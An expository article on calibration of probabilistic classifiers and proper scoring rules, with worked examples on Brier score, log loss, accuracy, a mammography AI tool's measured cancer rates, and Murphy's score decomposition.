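# Calibration and proper scoring of probabilistic classifiers, and the separation of probabilities from decisions

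## What a probabilistic classifier reports and what calibration means

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or mammograms into cancer and no cancer. A probabilistic classifier outputs a probability for each possible class, and those probabilities add up to one. With two classes, it only needs to report the probability of the event of interest, because the other class gets the remainder. Some models, such as logistic regression, produce probabilities directly, while others, such as support vector machines, produce a score that must be converted into a probability.

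Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and what happens. Among the cases to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.30, about 30 percent turn out to be events. A calibrated model can still be no help in telling one case from another, and ranking cases very well doesn't require calibration.

### Score, probability, label and action

In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) followed up 24,427 screening mammograms that radiologists at an American academic institution had read with the help of Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 98. A higher score means the examination is more suspicious, but a score of 80 does not mean an 80 percent chance of cancer.

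The vendor then converts the score into a label. Scores up to 42 are "low", 43 to 74 are "intermediate", and 75 or above are "elevated". This loses information, because 75 and 98 get the same label while 74 and 75 get different ones.

Finding the probability of cancer after an "elevated" result requires counting outcomes. Among women with no earlier breast surgery and no biopsy clip (a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking tissue), 595 examinations were labelled elevated and 81 of those women had cancer, or 13.6 percent. The figure was 5.5 percent (9 of 165) among women who had had surgery and 4.9 percent (8 of 162) among women with a clip. These last two figures are based on only a handful of cancers, but the upper ends of their confidence intervals (10.0 and 9.4 percent) are below the lower end for the first group (11.1 percent). Cancer was about equally common in all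 three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000. An elevated result meant less than half the probability of cancer in the surgery and clip groups because the software raised more false alarms in breasts that surgery or biopsy had altered.

The action is the decision to call the woman back for more tests. At this institution the radiologist made that decision, and the software's output was only advice. The decision depends on the probability of cancer and on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall. That comparison isn't in the mammogram, and it determines how high the probability has to be before recall is worthwhile.

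The word "calibrated" can mislead here. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* uses it to describe an earlier version of the same software, which converts the raw score into an examination score from 1 to 10 so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. A 10 places an examination in the most suspicious tenth. It does not give the proportion of women in that tenth who have cancer, which will vary with the population.

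### Definitions, and a table of 1,000 cases

X denotes the inputs the model receives about a case, and Y denotes the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event occurs and Y = 0 if it does not.

The base rate is P(Y = 1), the share of all cases in which the event occurs. The true conditional probability is P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of events among all cases in the population with exactly the inputs x. It is "true" only relative to those inputs, so a model that also received a blood test result would have a different probability to estimate. In practice, nobody can observe the true conditional probability directly, because few cases share every input.

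The third is the model's own output, f(x). The model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives out,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

The calibration condition groups cases by the forecast they received and ignores their inputs. The following example shows an invented classifier and the outcomes of 1,000 cases, where the event might be a disease that later tests confirm.

| Forecast probability | Cases | Events expected from the forecasts | Events that occurred | Observed frequency |
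|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0.60 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 210 | 210 | 0.21 |

The base rate is 0.21. Only the middle group is calibrated. The classifier's probabilities are too low in the first group and too high in the last. The predicted number of events still equals the observed number overall, because the shortfall of 30 events in the first group cancels the excess of 30 in the last.

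This classifier would therefore pass a check on the totals alone. In *Calibration*, a guide for people who build medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call agreement of the totals "mean calibration" and agreement at each forecast value "moderate calibration", which is the property in the formula above. Their most demanding level, "strong calibration", requires the forecast to match the observed proportion for every combination of inputs, and they describe it as utopian.

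The difference between those last two levels is easy to overlook. Suppose the 300 cases at 0.30 consist of 150 people whose true conditional probability is 0.10 and 150 for whom it is 0.50. That gives 15 + 75 = 90 events, so the forecast of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but wrong for every person. The mammograms provide a real example. Across all three groups of women, 98 of the 922 elevated examinations, or 10.6 percent, were cancer cases. A model that gave 10.6 percent to every elevated examination would be calibrated over the whole clinic, but its forecast would be too low for most women and about double the correct value for those with a clip or a history of surgery.

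### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Discrimination is how well a model gives higher probabilities to events than to non-events. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event is given a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5, a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and the classifier in the table has an AUC of 0.73.

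A model that ignores its inputs and gives every case 0.21 is calibrated, because 21 percent of the cases are events. But its AUC is 0.5, and anyone who acts on it must treat all 1,000 people alike, whatever losses they assign to the possible outcomes. The statistician Philip Dawid illustrates this in *On Individual Risk* (2014) with a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain every evening is calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces 0 or 100 percent and is always right.

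Conversely, a classifier can lose calibration while its ranking stays the same. Correcting the table's forecasts to the observed frequencies, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, makes the classifier calibrated. Halving these corrected forecasts to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 leaves the cases in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.73, but the forecasts now add up to 105 events where 210 occur. Measures that depend only on ranking cannot detect this error.

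Miscalibration in real models can change who gets treated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation, on 2 million British patients, of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham discriminated very slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776, and would be preferred on AUC alone, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20 percent, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

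Transpara's vendor also ranked the risk categories correctly but was less accurate about their cancer rates. It expected radiologists to find 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the low, intermediate and elevated categories. Among women with unaltered breasts, Ambinder and colleagues found 0.6, 10.4 and 136. The intermediate rate was clearly higher than expected, with a confidence interval from 8.2 to 13.2. The evidence that the elevated rate was lower than expected is weak, because its interval extends to 166. As in the invented table, the expected risk was too low at the lower end and perhaps too high at the top.

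Medical researchers check discrimination far more often than calibration, according to the systematic reviews that Van Calster and colleagues cite. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 survey of models for appendicitis in children, includes the same criticism.

### Origins in weather forecasting

Meteorologists met these problems early because they forecast the same kind of event every day and learn the outcome the next. They began by forecasting labels. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that over 95 percent of a series of tornado/no-tornado forecasts had been correct. Such high accuracy is easy to reach when the event is rare, because "no tornado" is nearly always right. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the episode as a turning point in the history of checking forecasts. Historians long credited W. E. Cooke, writing in 1906, with first treating a forecast's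 uncertainty explicitly, but *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that parts of the idea are older. According to *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* (Wilks), the first recognisably modern probability forecasts, which attached a number to a clearly defined event, may be those that Cleve Hallenbeck described in 1920.

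Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced what is now called the Brier score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that existing scoring schemes encouraged forecasters to game the system by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies, and warned that a good match is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1, where the most useful forecasts lie. The Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965. Each one is the probability that at least 0.01 inches of precipitation will fall at a given measuring point during the forecast period.

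Most writers now quote the definition of calibration from Dawid's 1982 paper. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. Dawid cited evidence from Murphy and Winkler that experienced weather forecasters mostly met this standard. The paper's main result is that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of turning out well calibrated. Dawid found this disturbing because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible forecaster would rule that out.

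### What a probability can mean for one case

Each of the 300 people with a forecast of 0.30 either has the disease or does not, which raises the question of what the 30 percent means for any one of them.

On a frequency reading, the number describes a group of people like her, so it depends on which similarities define the group. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid points out that the figure seems to come from a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure described those carriers as a group. Including her age, family history and habits would change the group and might change the number. With enough details, she would be the group's only member. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and more data does not solve it.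 Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics examination. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other examinations, or the rate at which other students fail this one. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

The 0.30 can also be read as a personal probability, which expresses the odds at which a particular forecaster would bet, given what that forecaster knows. Or it can be read as a propensity, a tendency in the situation itself, such as arsenic's tendency to kill. Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a propensity except by going back to frequencies. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability, even one for dice, is the output of a prediction method, for which someone chooses which features of the situation to keep and which function to apply to them. On that view, there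 is no further fact about the woman's risk for the 0.30 to match.

Calibration can be assessed without settling this dispute, because it compares forecasts with outcomes, not with "true" probabilities. Assessing it requires many cases, because a single outcome is compatible with any forecast strictly between 0 and 1. If five people each have a forecast of 0.90 and only three experience the event, that is weak evidence against the model, since three or fewer events would occur about 8 percent of the time even if 0.90 were right for each person and their outcomes were independent. With 60 events among 100 people, as in the table, the corresponding chance is below one in a trillion.

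The same kind of check does not work on a single case. Dawid discusses a paper on predicting violence that gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 99 percent for the success rate on a single deal in a card game the player wins three times in four. But the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100 percent, so such an interval does not describe it.

*The calibration question* (1984) rejects the long-run frequency criterion as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion. This objection has some merit, since the 90 events among the 300 people do not show that 0.30 was right for any one of them. But someone who planned for 90 events would have planned correctly, and Höltgen takes this kind of planning to be the purpose of having probabilities. Calibrated forecasts let us work out how many events will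 occur, though not which ones, and that number is useful when each event matters equally.

In principle, group frequencies can largely determine individual probabilities. Suppose two forecasters work from the same information, and both stay calibrated on every subset of days that someone could have picked out in advance using that information. Dawid shows that their forecasts for the same day must converge as the number of days grows without limit. This condition is demanding, and nothing guarantees that any forecaster can meet it. The result also helps little with finite data. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that two models can fit the observed averages equally well over a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about many of the individuals in them.

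## How a scoring rule rewards honest probabilities

Although one outcome cannot show whether a forecast was right, an evaluator can still grade the forecast, grade many others by the same formula, and take the average. A scoring rule is that formula. It takes the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 or 0, as before) and returns a number. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score: (y − p)²
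- Log loss: −ln p if the event occurred, and −ln(1 − p) if it did not

Lower is better for both, but some of the literature uses the opposite sign. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards to maximise. Most newer work minimises them, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. The forecaster's expected score is q times the score for an event plus (1 − q) times the score for a non-event. The rule is proper if reporting p = q minimizes this expected score for every q, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952. A strictly proper rule addresses Brier's worry about gaming because a forecaster who believes the probability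 is q expects a worse score from reporting anything else.

### Proofs for the Brier score and log loss

For the Brier score, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability. The squared term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In the table of 1,000 cases, the classifier gave 0.90 to a group in which 60 percent had the event, and its average Brier score in that group is 0.33. Reporting 0.60 would have scored 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.30 error. The remaining 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the outcomes, and no single probability for the whole group can remove it.

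For log loss, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. Log loss is therefore strictly proper too. (If q is exactly 0 or 1, the honest report scores zero and every other report scores more.)

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that for every smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected score is (p − q) multiplied by a weight that is never negative. The weight is constant for the Brier score. For log loss it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a forecast of 0.50 and about 101 at 0.01, so small changes in the forecast matter far more near 0 and 1.

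### Reasonable-looking scores that reward dishonesty

Absolute error, |y − p|, does not reward honest probabilities the way squared error does. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p and so has its lowest point at one end. The best report is therefore 0 when q is below one half and 1 when q is above it. For the 300 people whose observed frequency was 0.30, the honest forecast of 0.30 has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an average of 0.30.

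Buja and colleagues show that the square is the only power of the error that gives a proper rule. If the true probability is 0.10, a forecaster minimises the expected cube of the error by reporting 0.25, and the expected 1.5th power by reporting about 0.01. Powers above two move the best report towards 0.5, and powers between one and two move it towards the nearer of 0 and 1.

Absolute error can still be useful for finding the more likely class. Buja and colleagues relate it to the loss function behind support vector machines, which helps explain why those models produce scores that must be converted into probabilities. A doctor might also find forecasts near 0 and 1 easiest to work with. But *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) distinguishes such usefulness from the quality of a probabilistic model, which depends on how close its predictions are to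 the true probabilities.

Rescaling a proper score can also make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which for the Brier score is one minus the forecaster's score divided by the score of a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate. If a forecaster making a single forecast believes the event's probability is the base rate, 0.21, and the reference forecast is also 0.21, reporting about 0.02 gives the best expected skill score. This is because the reference score is small when the event does not occur, so dividing by it magnifies the forecaster's error in that case. Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy with showing in 1973 that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The skill score is therefore fairly safe for summarizing thousands of forecasts, but it is a poor basis for paying someone who makes only a few.

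### The convex function behind every proper score

Proper scores are easy to make. Draw any curve G over the interval from 0 to 1 that is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. When the forecaster reports p, draw the line that touches the curve at p. Pay the forecaster the height of that line at 1 if the event occurs, and its height at 0 if it does not. In symbols, the reward is

G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) for an event, and G(p) − pG′(p) for a non-event,

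where G′ is the slope of the curve. Reversing the sign turns the reward into a score where lower is better.

If the event has probability q, the expected reward is the height of the line at q. A convex curve never falls below a line that touches it, so this height can't exceed G(q). Reporting q gives an expected reward of G(q). If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report gives less, so the rule is strictly proper.

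Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex function, apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores. Under any proper rule, the expected reward for each possible report is a straight line in q. The best expected reward at each q is the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex. McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities.

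The expected loss from misreporting is the gap at q between the curve and the line:

G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and the gap is the squared distance (p − q)². For log loss, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another:

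q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The two divergences weight the same errors differently. In the running example, forecasting 0.90 where the frequency is 0.60 adds 0.09 per case to the Brier score, 36 times as much as forecasting 0.05 where the frequency is 0.10. The same errors add 0.311 and 0.021 to log loss, a ratio of about 15. Log loss penalizes the error in the low group relatively more because 0.05 is only half the correct value, even though the absolute difference is small.

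### Brier, log or spherical

A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector, which is √(p² + (1 − p)²) for two classes. Subtracting the result from one makes lower scores better. The table shows each rule's score for a confident forecast of an event that did not happen.

| Forecast for an event that did not occur | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical (one minus reward) |
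|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier and spherical scores barely distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, although the second forecast gives a non-event a tenth of the probability. If the event does not occur, log loss increases by about 2.3 each time that probability shrinks by a factor of ten. Buja and colleagues derived a harsher proper score from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its penalty for an error at 0.999 is more than ten times its penalty for an error at 0.90. They suspect that boosting works well despite this loss function rather than because of it.

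The choice of rule can change which model ranks first. Replacing the 0.60 with 0.999 in the recalibrated forecasts of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 gives a Brier score of 0.157, which still beats the 0.166 from giving everyone the base rate of 0.21. But the log loss is 0.655, much worse than the base rate's 0.514. Someone who would never treat 0.999 differently from 0.90 might reasonably accept the Brier ranking, but the log loss ranking is a better warning for someone who would skip a safety check at 0.999.

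The rules also differ on whether it is worse to be too confident or too cautious. If the true probability is 0.75, forecasts of 0.60 and 0.90 are equally far off and have the same expected Brier score. Misreporting adds 0.050 to the expected log loss for the cautious forecast and 0.092 for the confident one. The spherical score penalises the cautious forecast more, lowering its expected score by 0.028, compared with 0.018 for the confident one. *Contrasting probabilistic scoring rules* finds that this pattern holds in general, with log loss favouring errors towards more uncertainty and the spherical score favouring errors towards less.

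The main theoretical argument for log loss concerns events with three or more possible outcomes. Log loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. According to McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved half a century earlier that no other proper rule has this property, provided that the score is a differentiable function of that probability. McCutcheon shows that the differentiability condition is unnecessary.

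If Ann gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, Bob gives them 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, and the first outcome occurs, Ann gets the better logarithmic score because she gave that outcome a higher probability. Bob gets the better Brier and spherical scores because he spread his remaining probability more evenly. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, concludes that the quadratic (Brier) and spherical rules do poorly at this kind of ranking compared with the logarithmic rule. Bickel also finds that in many situations the logarithmic rule is the least distorted when forecasters care about their payments in a nonlinear way, for example because they dislike risk.

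According to Gneiting and Raftery, atmospheric scientists have argued that a score should also depend on the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, so that it gives credit for near misses. If the temperature turned out to be 20 degrees, on this view, a forecaster who put most of the probability on 19 did better than one who put most of it on 5. The disagreement does not arise with only two classes, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

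The case for the Brier score is more practical. It stays between 0 and 1, and one wrong forecast made with certainty cannot ruin an otherwise good record. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), the statistician Frank Harrell considers log loss the gold standard in a sense, because minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting statistical models. But he describes the Brier score as the more common choice, because it is easier to interpret and to split into parts for calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is also the only proper rule for two classes, apart from rescaling, that penalises a forecast of 0.60 when the true probability is 0.90 as much as a forecast of 0.90 when the true probability is 0.60. This follows from a condition Savage proved in 1971. The spherical score has the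 weakest case for classifiers. It is bounded, but so is the Brier score, and it is relatively lenient towards overconfidence, which is hard to justify in a medical model.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model labels correctly. A model usually predicts an event when the probability it assigns exceeds 0.5. In the running example, the classifier predicts "no" for the 900 people with forecasts of 0.05 or 0.30, and 750 of those labels are correct. It predicts "yes" for the other 100, and 60 of those are correct. Its accuracy is 0.81. Correcting the forecasts to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 changes no labels, so accuracy stays at 0.81.

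| Forecasts | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.05, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.152 | 0.489 |
| Recalibrated: 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.141 | 0.446 |
| Base rate for everyone: 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.166 | 0.514 |

A model that always predicts "no" has an accuracy of 0.79, so the classifier gets only two more labels per hundred right. Forecasts of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 for the three groups would also give an accuracy of 0.81. Lowering the last forecast from 0.51 to 0.49 would change that group's 100 labels to "no" and cut accuracy to 0.79. Raising it from 0.51 to 0.90 would leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each forecast falls.

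Writers disagree about whether to call accuracy improper. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper, as do Buja and colleagues. The true probability always gives the highest expected accuracy, but so does any other probability on the same side of 0.5. Harrell's 2017 article calls accuracy improper in the title and "not a strictly proper scoring rule" in the text. The wording in the text is accurate, and the distinction affects how to read Harrell's best-known example.

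Harrell simulated 400 people, 57 percent of whom had the event. The true log odds of the event, ln(q/(1 − q)), were 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men, so both age and sex affected the risk. Harrell fitted four logistic regressions and labelled a person as having the event if the predicted probability exceeded 0.5. The full results are in the slides for *Information Allergy* (Harrell, 2010).

| Predictors in the model | Accuracy | AUC | Likelihood-ratio chi-square |
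|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.573 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.588 | 0.589 | 12.4 |
| Age | 0.622 | 0.592 | 10.5 |
| Age and sex | 0.600 | 0.639 | 22.8 |

Accuracy was highest for the model that left out sex. The chi-square statistic, which grows as a model's log loss on the data falls, was more than twice as large for the model with both predictors as for the model without sex. Adding a predictor never worsens a model's fit to its own data, but an irrelevant one would very rarely improve it this much (P = 0.0005).

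The accuracy gap is about nine people out of 400. Because the true probabilities maximise expected accuracy, the correct model would be more accurate in a large enough population. The example therefore shows that accuracy is noisy, not that it systematically favours bad models. Even so, a researcher with 400 patients who relied on accuracy would have discarded a real predictor.

Harrell's slides also contrast two reviews of studies that used gene activity to predict cancer outcomes. One review used accuracy and a single split of the data, and found no signal in five of seven published studies. The other used AUC and repeated cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set, and found signals in six of seven. The second review also used more suitable statistical tests, so the choice of accuracy or AUC may explain only some of the difference.

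Proper scores avoid this waste because they use the whole probability. They can also be justified in terms of decisions, because each one averages the costs of decisions over a range of cost ratios.

### Training a model with a proper score

A score that rewards honest forecasters should also be a good objective for training a model. Logistic regression and most neural-network classifiers minimise log loss, and trainers can use the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning. With unlimited data and a family of models that includes the true probabilities, minimising a strictly proper score finds those probabilities. Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways.

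The family of models may be too limited. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with a single input x. Half the cases are non-events, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are events, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The two groups overlap between −1 and 1, where the true probability of an event is 0.5. But logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 to about 0.81 across the overlap, so nearly all its forecasts there differ from the true probability.

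Logistic regression chooses the miscalibrated curve in this example because that curve has a log loss of about 0.42. Giving everyone a probability of 0.5 would be calibrated, but would have a log loss of 0.69. The curve separates events from non-events well enough to outweigh its calibration errors. Błasiok and colleagues use the example to challenge the claim, in the user guide for the popular programming library scikit-learn, that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss.

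Overfitting causes a different problem. A large network can learn to label every training case correctly and then keep lowering its training loss by moving its forecasts closer to 0 and 1. Suppose it always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99 but is right on only 90 percent of new cases. Its log loss on the new cases is 0.47, whereas a forecast of 0.90 would have given 0.33. This overconfidence can't be detected from the training loss, because the network made no mistakes on the training data.

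Even a suitable model with little room to overfit learns from a finite sample. If the event occurred in 60 of 100 training cases in a group, the best-fitting forecast is 0.60, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70.

Błasiok and colleagues identify when a low proper loss does bring calibration. Their condition uses adjustment functions, which can change a forecast of 0.90 to 0.60 but must treat all forecasts of 0.90 alike. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment function would lower its expected loss. If the model is calibrated, the event has probability p among the cases given p, so replacing p with another forecast cannot lower a proper loss in expectation. If the model is not calibrated, replacing each forecast with the observed frequency among the cases that received it lowers the loss. In the running example, changing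 0.05 to 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.60 cuts the Brier score from 0.1515 to 0.141, so the model is not calibrated.

This condition doesn't require the model to be anywhere near the best possible one. The forecast of 0.21 for everyone passes.

Requiring that no function at all can help is too strict for real models, so the paper also proves an approximate version. It allows only gentle adjustments, in which the amount added to a forecast cannot change faster than the forecast itself. Let g be the largest reduction in expected Brier score that a gentle adjustment can achieve. Let c be the smooth calibration error, a measure of miscalibration that equals zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. To find it, multiply each case's error, y − p, by a gently varying function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1, take the average, and choose the function that makes this average largest. Then

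c² ≤ g ≤ 2c.

In the running example, c is 0.0255 and g is 0.0105, which lies between the bounds of 0.00065 and 0.051. If gentle adjustments can barely improve the score, the calibration error must be small, and the reverse also holds. Similar bounds hold for log loss when the adjustments apply to the log odds.

The condition helps explain which models are calibrated. A decision tree sorts cases into final groups and gives each group a probability. Training can already change any of those probabilities, so no adjustment is left to make. Logistic regression cannot adjust its probabilities this freely because its curve has a fixed shape. A deep network can make most gentle adjustments with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network will already have made any that help. They describe parts of this account as informal and speculative, but they prove a guarantee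 for an idealised procedure that minimises the Brier score plus a penalty for complexity. The guarantee holds if the family of models includes every gently adjusted version of its members and each adjustment adds little complexity.

These results concern the loss on the whole population, but a training algorithm uses only a sample. Błasiok and colleagues use that difference to explain why earlier image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets perfectly, were poorly calibrated while many newer networks are not. With enough data, a low training loss means a low loss on new cases as well. But if the training set is too small, adjusting the predictions can lower the loss on new cases without lowering the training loss, so finding those adjustments takes data the model was not trained on.

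## Splitting a score into calibration error and information

Recalibration lowers the running example's Brier score from 0.1515 to 0.1410, so most of the score wasn't caused by miscalibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score exactly into three parts: the uncertainty of the event, how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and calibration error.

### Murphy's decomposition

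Put all the cases with the same forecast into one group. Group k contains a share w of the cases, its forecast is p, and the event occurs in a fraction o of it. The base rate is b. By the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, the average score within a group is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² + Σ w·o(1 − o).

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the refinement loss, which is the score that remains after perfect recalibration. It splits again, because the average of o over the groups is b, and so the average of o² exceeds b² by the variance of o:

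Σ w·o(1 − o) = b(1 − b) − Σ w(o − b)².

The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty, which is also the score for giving everyone the base rate. The last sum is the resolution, or how much the event's frequency varies from group to group. Therefore

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

| Forecast | Share of cases | Observed frequency | Resolution | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
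| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.11² = 0.0073 | 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015 |
| 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.09² = 0.0024 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 × 0.39² = 0.0152 | 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.0090 |
| All cases | 1 | 0.21 | 0.0249 | 0.0105 |

The uncertainty is 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659, so the score is 0.1659 − 0.0249 + 0.0105 = 0.1515. The 100 cases forecast at 0.90 account for 61 percent of the resolution and 86 percent of the calibration error.

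Perfect recalibration removes only the calibration error of 0.0105. The uncertainty depends only on the population, and the resolution depends on how the classifier sorts cases into groups, not on the probability it assigns to each group. Swapping the predictions 0.05 and 0.90 would leave the resolution at 0.0249, but it would make the AUC and calibration much worse.

Murphy's derivation was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by subtracting scores. Calibration error is the score of the issued forecasts minus that of the recalibrated forecasts (0.1515 − 0.1410). Resolution is the score of the base rate minus that of the recalibrated forecasts (0.1659 − 0.1410).

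Siegert's version also allows a reference forecast that is harder to beat than the base rate. One example uses forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, with a score measured in degrees. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees relative to a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature. The second figure is lower because summers were getting warmer and the simple prediction already reflected some of that warming.

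Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", even though a larger value means less reliable forecasts. Machine-learning researchers often call it "calibration loss". The formula is exact when a model uses a limited set of forecast values, as here. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that it is not exact for continuous forecasts, which analysts usually have to sort into bins.

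### The same split for any proper score

Nothing in the argument depends on squares. Let c be the calibrated version of a forecast, meaning the frequency of the event among all cases that received that forecast. Every proper score has a divergence d, the expected loss from misreporting, and an entropy e, the expected score of an honest report. Among the cases with forecast p, the expected score is d(p, c) + e(c), so over all cases

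expected score = average of d(p, c) + average of e(c).

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement loss. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg established this two-part split for proper scores in 1983. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to events with any finite number of outcomes. It also expressed the refinement loss as the entropy of the base rate minus a resolution term, as Murphy had done for the Brier score.

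The running example's log loss of 0.489 splits into an uncertainty of 0.514, a resolution of 0.068 and a calibration error of 0.044, all rounded. Miscalibration cancels 64 percent of the benefit of resolution under log loss, compared with 42 percent under the Brier score, so how much a given miscalibration matters depends on the scoring rule.

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, also separate out the part of the calibration error caused by the average forecast missing the base rate. In the running example this part is zero, since the forecasts add up to the correct 210 events. For the halved forecasts of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, it makes up most of the calibration error of 0.0173. Their average is 0.105 too low, so adding 0.105 to every forecast would reduce the error by 0.105², or 0.0110. Someone who knew the base rate could make this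 correction without knowing any individual outcome.

### Grouping loss

The 0.1410 that survives recalibration may still include avoidable loss. Some of it comes from chance, which no model with the same inputs could remove. The rest comes from giving the same number to cases whose true conditional probabilities differ. Kull and Flach call this second part the grouping loss. If q is the true conditional probability given the inputs, the full split is

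expected score = average of d(p, c) + average of d(c, q) + average of e(q),

or calibration error plus grouping loss plus irreducible loss. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of q among cases with the same forecast, averaged over all the forecasts.

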